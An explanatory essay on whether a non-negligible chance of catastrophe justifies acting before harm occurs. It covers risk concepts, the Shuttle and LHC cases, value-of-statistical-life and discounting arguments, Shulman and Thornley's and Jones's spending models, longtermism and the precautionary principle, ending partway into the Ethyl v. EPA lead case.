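# Does a Real Chance of Future Catastrophe Justify Acting Before Any Harm Has Occurred?

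## Risk, harm and the argument for acting early

People regularly spend money and effort guarding against disasters that have not happened. Astronomers track asteroids that will almost certainly miss the Earth, and engineers build bridges to bear two or three times the heaviest load they expect. Most people accept some form of the argument for doing this, which is that if the probability of a catastrophe is too high to ignore, and acting now would make it less likely or less severe, it makes sense to act before anyone is harmed. A catastrophe here is an event that kills or ruins a very large number of people. Disputes over pandemics, nuclear war and new technologies are often about whether this argument holds in the particular case. People in these disputes disagree partly because they mean different things by "risk".

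### Harm, hazard and risk

A harm is a setback to someone's life, health or interests that has happened or is happening, such as a broken wrist. A hazard is a thing or situation that could cause harm. A risk is a possible harm, described by both how likely it is and how bad it would be. If a workshop stores a drum of solvent, the drum is a hazard and the fire it might cause is a risk. Extinguishers and a smoking ban lower the risk without removing the hazard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) uses inflammable materials to explain why safety engineers would rather replace a dangerous substance than guard it. While the material is there, an unforeseen chain of events can still set it on fire.

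People use the word "risk" more loosely than this in ordinary speech. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) separates five common meanings, with smoking as its example. Lung cancer is a "risk" of smoking (the unwanted event), smoking is itself a health "risk" (the cause), and the "risk" that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50 per cent (the probability). Professional risk analysts usually use a fourth meaning, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Adding up these products for all the possible outcomes gives the expected loss. If a cyclist leaves a £600 bicycle unlocked in a street where thieves take one such bicycle in twenty each day, her expected loss is £30 a day, although on any given day she loses either £600 or nothing.

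Hansson's fifth meaning of risk concerns what the decision-maker knows. An insurer pricing a driver's policy can use the accident records of millions of earlier drivers. Economists call this a choice under risk, which Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* defines as one where the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities or thinks it suitable to act as if she did. A school-leaver wondering whether her trade will still exist in forty years has no comparable records. When nobody can give well-supported probabilities for the outcomes, the choice is made under deep uncertainty. The border between the two is not sharp. Hansson points out that only the fair dice and coins of textbooks have probabilities that anyone knows for certain, so treating a real decision as one with known probabilities always simplifies it. Ignorance is also different from danger. A walker who cannot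 tell whether a grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison.

### One round in six chambers

Suppose someone loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at another person and pulls the trigger. The chance of a shot is one in six. Five times in six the other person is uninjured, though some philosophers would count the exposure itself as a harm. It is then true that nobody has been hurt, but this doesn't show that the risk was lower than one in six, and the risk is one in six again once someone spins the cylinder. Three pulls in a row, with a spin before each, all land on empty chambers about 58 per cent of the time, and after another spin the chance of a shot on the fourth pull is still one in six. If nobody spins the cylinder between pulls, each pull without a shot uses up an empty chamber,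 so the chance of a shot rises to one in five, then one in four.

The example is clear because everyone knows what is in the cylinder. With most hazards the probability is uncertain, so we can learn something, sometimes a great deal, about it from a record without harm.

### The argument in five premises

Written out, the case for early action runs as follows.

1. The catastrophe can happen.
2. Its probability is not negligible.
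3. It would be extremely bad.
4. Something done now would reduce its probability or its size.
5. That action costs less than it is worth.

So we should act now.

Without premise 1 there is no risk, only a fear like the walker's fear of the grass snake. People can seldom prove a catastrophe impossible, because the proof is only as good as the theory behind it. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) note in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that the LHC could not create a black hole under Einstein's theory of gravity, but they also examine more speculative theories under which it could.

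The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. Without it, the argument would call for action against any disaster that someone can describe, including disasters that the precautions themselves might conceivably cause. A probability is non-negligible if it is high enough that it should affect the decision, but how high that is remains disputed. The threshold seems to depend on the stakes. Hansson imagines that he has opened a revolver, checked it carefully and concluded that it is empty. He would say that he knows it is unloaded, but if somebody then asked to point it at his head and pull the trigger, he would reasonably refuse. He has learned nothing new about the gun, but a chance of error that he could ignore while tidying up matters once his life depends on it.

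Premise 3 makes it hard to learn by trial and error. If the harm were small, people could let it happen, see what went wrong and repair the damage, as they do with most product faults. A small harm may still be worth preventing, but a small chance of one hardly deserves attention.

Without premise 4, there is a danger but no remedy. *Extinction of the human species* mentions potential catastrophes so large that humans could not at present avoid them or defend against them. The most anyone can do about these is find out whether a defence is feasible. The word "now" also matters, because if the same step would work equally well in ten years, the premise gives no reason to take it today.

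If premise 5 fails, the precaution is worse than the risk. Its downsides include any benefits that people give up, any new dangers it creates, and whatever the same money and effort would have achieved elsewhere. If "worth" is read loosely, all five premises could be true of two precautions when there is money for only one. So "worth" has to mean worth more than the alternatives, including waiting.

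### Two opposite mistakes

It is a mistake to infer that there is no risk because no harm has occurred so far. Hansson describes an engineer deciding whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, the bridge has a 50 per cent chance of falling. She leaves it as it is, and it holds. Anyone who judges decisions by their outcomes would have to say she decided correctly, but few people would say so. A contributor to a magazine of the computing association USENIX imagines a member of the public reasoning in the same way about a crippling cyberattack: "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

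NASA made this mistake with the Space Shuttle. After the Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that reviewers had often taken the safe return of earlier flights as proof that the next could run the same risk. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion on one flight was only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Feynman answered that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

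The Shuttle's record could not have settled that disagreement. Twenty-four flights had returned before the Challenger was lost, but a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of destruction on each flight will survive twenty-four flights 79 per cent of the time. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper report on a later NASA study that put the risk far higher, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. On those figures the programme had only about a 7 per cent chance of reaching its twenty-fifth flight intact, so either the crews were lucky or the study somewhat overestimated the risk. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, calculated that the risk did not improve appreciably over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources, and that it fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them.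 Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, counts 133 successful missions and two disasters over the Shuttle's whole life, or one loss in about 68 flights.

The opposite mistake is to infer that we must act merely because a catastrophe could happen, which skips everything after premise 1. When mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, nearly everyone agrees that the airline should delay the flight, even if the engine later turns out to be sound. The mechanics have a specific reason for their suspicion, and a delay does far less harm than a crash. If the fact that engines can fail were reason enough to delay a flight, no aircraft would ever take off. A mere possibility is an outcome that nobody can rule out, but for which nobody has given specific evidence or a mechanism. Philosophers have proposed several tests for which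 mere possibilities deserve attention.

### When a clean record is evidence

How much a clean record proves depends first on its length. If an event has probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of *n* occasions without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* clean trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a single death.

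When the record is short, an estimate of risk depends mostly on what people had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. Radiologists have long injected patients with an agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8 per cent, twelve times that of the old one. But doctors already know something about such agents, so Winkler and colleagues take the old agent's rate as their best guess for the new one, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is less than five times as high. Combined with that prior knowledge, the same 167 cases bring the upper bound down to 0.11 per cent.

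The past exposures must also have been to the same hazard. Defenders of the LHC could point to cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that strike the atmosphere with energies as high as the collider's and higher. Ellis and colleagues estimate that over 3 × 10²² such particles have hit the Earth since it formed, while each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of the whole experimental programme about a hundred thousand times. The match is imperfect in one respect, because new particles created by cosmic rays would move fast and some might fly straight through the Earth, whereas those from a collider would tend to be slow and might stay. Ellis and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast particles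 and have survived the bombardment.

Someone must also have been in a position to notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Even a thorough search can miss real harm. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 10.5 per cent, which is five extra cases, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

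In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) argue that the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. This record might be misleading, since a species can study its past only if it has survived long enough to develop science. They tested for this bias with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. If that step happens by chance at a steady rate, correcting for the bias raises the bound by less than a factor of two. The record would be weak evidence only if developing science early was next to impossible, which they think implausible. They stress that the bound covers natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes and gives no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare, which our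 ancestors did not face.

A hazard that does not yet exist has no record. The rule of three cannot be applied to it, because the rule divides by the number of trials without harm, which is zero. The lack of a record is not evidence of danger either. Anyone arguing about such a hazard has to reason from mechanisms and comparable cases, and the quality of that reasoning is most of what the parties can dispute.

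### From research to prohibition

Acting early can mean anything from research to prohibition. Research is usually the least expensive option. CERN's management, for example, commissioned safety reviews of its collider, and *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay an earlier machine on Long Island over similar fears. Monitoring costs more. After airbags became common around 1990, engineers studied real crashes, found injuries that their laboratory tests had missed and changed the design. Preparation, such as putting lifeboats on a ship, goes further, and restriction, such as allowing a drug only in hospitals, goes further still. Prohibition generally involves the greatest loss, because it gives up all the benefits of the thing along with the danger. Opponents of the colliders sought a court-ordered ban, an attempt discussed in *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

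Judged by expected loss, an action is worth taking when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds *C*/(*f* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of the action, *f* is the share of the danger it removes, and *L* is the size of the loss. The invented figures below are for a catastrophe that would cost £100 billion.

| Action | Cost | Share of the danger removed | Worth taking if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
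| Research | £1 million | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Monitoring | £10 million | 20% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Preparation | £50 million | 25% | 1 in 500 |
| Restriction | £500 million | 50% | 1 in 100 |
| Prohibition | £5 billion | 100% | 1 in 20 |

If the probability is 1 in 5,000, prohibition would cost far more than it is worth, and research would cost far less. A danger can therefore be too unlikely to justify a ban but still likely enough to justify study. Research does not remove the danger by itself, so its 10 per cent is the chance that it leads to a remedy that people use. The order of the rows can also change. For example, a workshop may find it cheaper to replace its solvent than to guard it for twenty years.

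### Four views and three questions

Those who act on the expected loss would fill in such a table as honestly as they can and follow it, even if no harm has occurred yet. Others hold that a grave and plausible danger can justify protective measures even when nobody can estimate its probability. Those who prefer to wait for evidence would delay expensive measures until the danger is clearer, because early measures often target the wrong thing. Some would put people who are already suffering ahead of people whom a risk may never harm.

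These positions overlap, and a sensible person might hold one about asteroids and another about a food additive. They differ on three questions. The first is how likely a possibility must be before it counts at all. The second is whether it is safe to wait for a warning, or whether the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself. The third is whether work on possible catastrophes takes money and attention away from present harms, or whether those resources would have gone somewhere else anyway.

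## The case for acting on the expected loss

People who act on the expected loss treat a possible catastrophe much as homeowners treat the risk of fire. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is £300, but many owners would pay £400 to insure it before there is any sign of fire, because losing the house would be far more than a thousand times as bad for them as losing £300. By the same reasoning, a 1 per cent chance of losing everything is a reason to pay quite a lot now.

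Insurance is only a partial analogy for preventing a catastrophe. An insurer compensates the owner after a fire, but nobody could compensate the victims of an event that killed most of humanity. Prevention is more like rewiring an old house. An insurance payout is the same however good the wiring was, but the value of rewiring depends on how much safer it makes the house. Most of the difficulty with this view lies in estimating how much preventive measures would reduce the risk from pandemics and wars.

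Governments already pay for crash barriers and cleaner air, which prevent deaths among people whom nobody can name in advance. Officials compare the cost of such measures with the value of preventing those deaths, a method called cost-benefit analysis. Supporters of acting on the expected loss argue that if this method is good enough for a road junction, it is also good enough for nuclear war, so catastrophes need no special rule. To use cost-benefit analysis, officials need a price for a small reduction in the risk of death.

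### The value of a statistical life

That price is the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death averted. In an example from *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so one death is expected. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. In a 2022 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, the agency's science advisers noted that the term has long caused confusion. It sounds like the price of a particular person's life, but the example doesn't show what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

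Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or they can observe what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. If window cleaners on tall buildings face an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and earn $1,000 more than similar workers on the ground, their wages imply a value of $10 million for preventing one death. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. But workers may not know how dangerous a job is, or may have no safer one to choose, and people who answer a survey don't have to pay the amount they state.

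According to the EPA (2024), analysts would ideally base the value of a statistical life on the people a policy affects and the kind of risk it reduces, but they rarely have the time or money for that, so they borrow an existing estimate. The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012 because prices and incomes have risen.

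Governments can also decline to use such figures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026), the EPA will no longer put a dollar value on the deaths its soot and ozone limits prevent, though it will still estimate what the limits cost industry. The Trump administration argues that the old estimates gave a false impression of precision, and the agency says it still considers health effects. But a safety rule can hardly pass a cost-benefit test if only its costs are in dollars.

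### Discounting

A precaution usually costs money now and prevents deaths later. Analysts therefore discount future benefits, reducing them by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 7 per cent a year, a benefit of $100 in ten years counts as $51 today. One reason to discount is that the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Another is that people prefer good things sooner. The second reason is harder to accept when the benefit is somebody else's life, since a death in 2050 is as bad for the victim as a death today.

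Over long periods, the choice of discount rate makes a large difference. If a life is worth $10 million today, preventing a death a hundred years from now counts as about $1.4 million at 2 per cent a year and about $11,500 at 7 per cent.

US officials have changed the discount rate more than once. The 2003 rules for judging regulations used 7 and 3 per cent. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 per cent in 2023, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* recounts, and the Trump administration brought the old rates back in 2025. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, likewise restored guidance from 1992 for federal spending programmes. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, thinks there was a case for going below 7 per cent but considers 3 per cent easier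 to defend than the 1.7 per cent in the first draft of the Biden rules. The British government uses 3.5 per cent, made up of 1.5 for impatience and 2 for economic growth, on the theory that an extra pound will matter less to richer people.

### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley apply this ordinary method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people, their threshold for a global catastrophe. They propose a ten-year programme for the US government. It would spend about $300 billion on defences against pandemics, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network for detecting unfamiliar germs in sewage and rivers. It would also spend up to $10 billion each on reducing the risks from nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). These items total about $320 billion, but Shulman and Thornley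 allow $400 billion in their calculation.

It runs as follows.

1. The programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine. If Americans face the same odds as everyone else, each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points.
3. Among 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
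4. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme costs less than that, so it passes. Each American would pay about $1,200 to reduce their chance of being killed by 1 in 1,800, which is not an outlandish price by road-safety standards. But that reduction is an average over two very different outcomes. If the estimate is right, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the money prevents no global catastrophe, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it saves more than 180 million Americans.

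The result doesn't depend on concern for the distant future. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. The calculation leaves out foreigners. If it counted them equally, the programme would be expected to save at least 5 million lives, at about $80,000 each.

### How much the programme has to achieve

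The later steps use official figures and fairly conventional assumptions, but the 0.1 points in step 1 are Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They say they don't have room for a full defence, and instead ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours. These worlds differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and each possibility is as common among them as the evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this "a low bar" and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, in which case the benefits would be more than five times the costs.

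The imagined worlds make the claim easier to understand, but they are not evidence for it. A sceptic could look at the same set and see one success in 100,000. The bar seems low because of Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the danger. Relying mainly on figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of a global catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at about 1.85 per cent per decade. On that estimate the programme needs to remove only about a twentieth of the danger, but if the true chance were 0.1 per cent, it would have to remove all of it. Those who prefer to wait for evidence doubt that anyone can estimate such probabilities well enough to know whether the true figure is closer to 1.85 or 0.1 per cent.

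The table below gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the programme's cost. The first row uses Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, and the others vary the value of a statistical life and the discount rate.

| Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Worth of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut that justifies $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
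| $7 million | 3% | $945 billion | 0.042 points |
| $14.2 million | 7% | $1,310 billion | 0.031 points |
| $14.2 million | 2% | $2,114 billion | 0.019 points |

The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points on the cautious assumptions and about 0.02 on the generous ones. If it achieved only 0.01 points, it would not break even in any row of the table. The choice of discount rate can change the threshold by a factor of two or so, but informed people could easily disagree about the programme's effect by a factor of ten.

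Shulman and Thornley's second argument avoids some of this guesswork by starting from events that have happened. One estimate puts the total cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics about that bad have struck roughly once a century, so the yearly chance is around 1 per cent. Cutting that chance to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Shulman and Thornley still have to assume that the measures would prevent about one such pandemic in five, and the argument doesn't support the nuclear and AI parts of the programme.

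In comments on an online copy of *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Ord argued that showing the whole programme is worth its cost doesn't show that every part is, because a government can buy some parts without the others. For example, if the best half of the spending produced 90 per cent of the benefit, the other half would cost $200 billion and return $65 billion. He also remarked that officials usually frown on analyses in which a large spending decision depends on a speculative estimate.

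His third criticism was that the calculation justifies the programme only for a large, rich country. Britain has about a fifth of the American population and, he reckoned, values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so its ratio of benefits to costs would be 25 times worse. The danger to humanity is the same, but each government counts only its own citizens, and if a small country paid for the programme, most of the benefit would go to other countries. Shulman and Thornley replied that their main calculation was deliberately cautious and that countries could share the bill. Ord agreed that sharing would help, but pointed out that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

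### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the risk from Covid. Covid carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and in response Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 per cent of GDP. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. If giving up 4 per cent of GDP was a reasonable response to the smaller danger, giving up a similar share might be reasonable for the larger one.

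Jones doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, and says there is little sense that 4 per cent was the right amount. The comparison is also limited because Covid was already killing people by the time Americans stayed at home. Their behaviour shows what they will give up once a danger is visible, but the dispute here is over what to give up beforehand.

His model has a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety for a period of ten years. At the end of it, a one-off extinction risk either strikes or does not. Spending reduces the risk, with diminishing returns. In a slightly rearranged form, his equation is

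remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^Y]

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, ξ is the proportion of this removable share that a full year's GDP would eliminate, and *Y* is the total spending in years of GDP. Jones sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at one half, and values a life at $10 million.

With these numbers, the optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. When Jones changed one assumption at a time, the optimum ranged from 5.9 per cent, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 per cent, if people also care about a future generation as large as the present one. He then ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds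 of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Under the main settings, the optimum also falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective or if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

However, the recommended amounts look too high even on Jones's own value of life. He notes that removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. Spread over ten years, that is $10,000 a year, or about 12 per cent of GDP per person. Yet the model's recommended spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP per person a year to remove only a third of the risk. The equations appear to count one year of spending but the safety that ten years of it would buy. If the full cost is counted, the first dollar spent at the main settings buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. With an initial risk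 of 5 per cent, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth, so some spending could still be justified after the correction. The percentages from the simulations are probably still wrong, because they come from the same equations.

Jones also differs sharply from Shulman and Thornley on how much spending reduces risk. At Jones's main settings, $400 billion would reduce the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, which is a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume and well short of their break-even point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Jones considers only AI and most of the $400 billion is for pandemics. Both rest on assumptions rather than measurements, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends largely on which one is used.

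### Counting people who do not yet exist

The argument so far has covered only people alive now or within a few years. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is a key moral priority, believe this leaves out most of what is at stake. Nick Bostrom, Ord, and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended versions of this view. They are particularly concerned with existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a loss from which humanity can never recover. The best-known version of the argument, as Shulman and Thornley summarise it, is that the expected number of future people is enormous, that their lives will be good on average, and that, other things being equal, it is better if more good lives are lived. An existential catastrophe would then be an overwhelming loss even apart from the deaths it caused.

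Suppose that 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million future lives in expectation. Hardly any other use of money could save as many. There is a separate dispute about whether such small probabilities should carry so much weight.

Many people reject the idea that it is a loss if a possible future person never exists. A couple who decide against having a child don't seem to have wronged anyone, and some philosophers think the same is true of humanity as a whole. Public opinion on this seems unsettled. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley describe, 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. That rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they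 asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

### Does the longtermist argument demand too much?

Shulman and Thornley want governments to spend far more on preventing catastrophes, but they think the best-known longtermist argument goes too far. If a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction really is worth 100 million lives, a simple count of lives would favour it even if it killed 50 million people now living. They say a government that followed the argument consistently might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, or pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a slight danger. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it, and that there would be something wrong with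 imposing it on citizens who had not agreed to the sacrifice.

Ord replies that people can give future generations great weight without accepting unlimited sacrifice. Most of us believe that people matter equally wherever they were born, yet we don't think a government may ruin its own citizens whenever this would help more people abroad. We think there are limits to what anyone may demand of one person for the benefit of others, and the same limits could protect the present generation. Ord does not accept the strongest form of longtermism. He also thinks some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on adding up future lives, such as a duty not to be the generation that breaks a chain of some 10,000 before it. His long-term target for spending on existential risks is large but affordable, at about 1 per cent of world output.

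In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) explore the similarly moderate position that people judging an institution should give significant weight to its very long-term effects while leaving room for other considerations.

Shulman and Thornley accept that the view that future people matter, but only within limits, doesn't demand excessive spending. They object that it is little help to a government setting a budget. An official who holds this view still doesn't know how much risk a programme must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. Cost-benefit analysis provides a threshold, even if the numbers that go into it are shaky.

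Shulman and Thornley propose a compromise in which the calculation includes concern for the future, measured by what living people will pay for it. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like shelters, from which a few survivors could rebuild after a disaster. Longtermists could still try to persuade people to give more. Shulman and Thornley also argue that going further would achieve fairly little, because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered germ escapes and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would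 reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

This probably narrows the gap between the two policies, but by how much is again a matter of judgement. Ord doubts that cost-benefit analysis will persuade voters or politicians, many of whom find it boring or repellent. He thinks appeals to future generations may win support for the same measures.

### Risk in later centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the longtermist calculation using longtermists' own assumptions. Saving humanity from extinction this century secures a vast future only if humanity also survives the centuries after it. Many longtermists believe the present risk is very high. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If the danger stayed at that level, we should not expect a future of 100 trillion people, because some later catastrophe would almost certainly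 come first.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk, *r*. If humanity is certain to survive the present century, its expected future, counting this century, is worth *v*/*r*. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of reaching that future by *r*, so the gain is *r* × *v*/*r* = *v*, the value of a single century. If the risk is one in six, the expected future is worth six centuries, and removing this century's risk gains one-sixth of that. If the risk is one in 1,000, the expected future is worth a thousand centuries, and the gain is one-thousandth of that. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't change the gain, because it shortens the expected future in the same proportion.

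The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". Humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself and has not yet learned to protect itself, but if it survives the next century or two, better institutions or settlements in space may make it much safer. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, removing a present risk of one in six would add more than 1,600 centuries to humanity's expected future. A gain of that size requires the risk to fall very far and stay low. If the risk fell only to one in 100, the gain would be about 17 centuries, which is still large but far below the astronomical figures that produce the overshoot.

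Longtermists therefore need evidence of danger now and some reason to expect a long period of safety later. Shulman and Thornley don't need that forecast, because they count only people who would be alive when the catastrophe struck.

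## The case for precaution without a probability

Estimates of how much a given sum would reduce the risk of catastrophe differ widely. People who favour precaution think a government shouldn't have to settle such disagreements before it acts. In their view, it can be justified in restricting an activity if there are good grounds for thinking the activity could cause a catastrophe, even if nobody can say how likely that is. A parent who finds unlabelled tablets on the kitchen floor moves them out of a toddler's reach without estimating the chance that they are poisonous. She knows that some tablets poison children, and moving these takes almost no effort. Precaution is harder to justify when the protective measure is expensive or creates other dangers.

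The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protective action before anyone has proven a danger. *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces it back at least to German environmental laws of the 1970s. Much of its appeal comes from cases like asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded such dangers because nobody had proven the link to disease, and by the time the link was proven, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

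### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that versions of the precautionary principle share a structure. Each has a damage condition (how bad the possible effect must be), a knowledge condition (how much people must know about the link between the activity and the effect) and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, the remedy follows. For example, a school kitchen might leave out a food if it could kill a pupil and a parent reports an earlier reaction. If the school required a doctor's certificate instead of a parent's word, the damage condition and the remedy would be the same, but the cooks would leave foods out less often.

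The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense. Sandin and colleagues classify the principle as a rule about which arguments are valid, and think it demands very little.

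About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They wanted precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes a third version from a 2015 book by the philosopher Daniel Steel. This version applies only to catastrophes.

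| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Steel, 2015 | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out or significantly restrict the activity |

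People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different versions from this table in mind. Steel's version has a drastic remedy, but few activities would trigger it. The Wingspread version would apply to a great many activities, including some that threaten only minor harm.

For a threat without a probability, the knowledge condition matters most. Rio and Wingspread do not require proof, but neither sets a minimum level of evidence. The bioethicist David Resnik suggests that a threat should be plausible, which he judges by scientific standards such as whether it fits what is already known and whether there are precedents or close analogies. For example, if a new solvent closely resembles one that causes cancer, someone who knows some chemistry can recognize it as a plausible threat before anyone has tested it or estimated a probability.

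### Lead in petrol

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), American judges on the D.C. Circuit had to decide how much evidence a precautionary law requires. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams a gallon. Ethyl and other companies that made lead additives or refined petrol challenged the rules in court. A smaller panel of judges struck the rules down, but all nine judges then reheard the case and upheld them by five to four.

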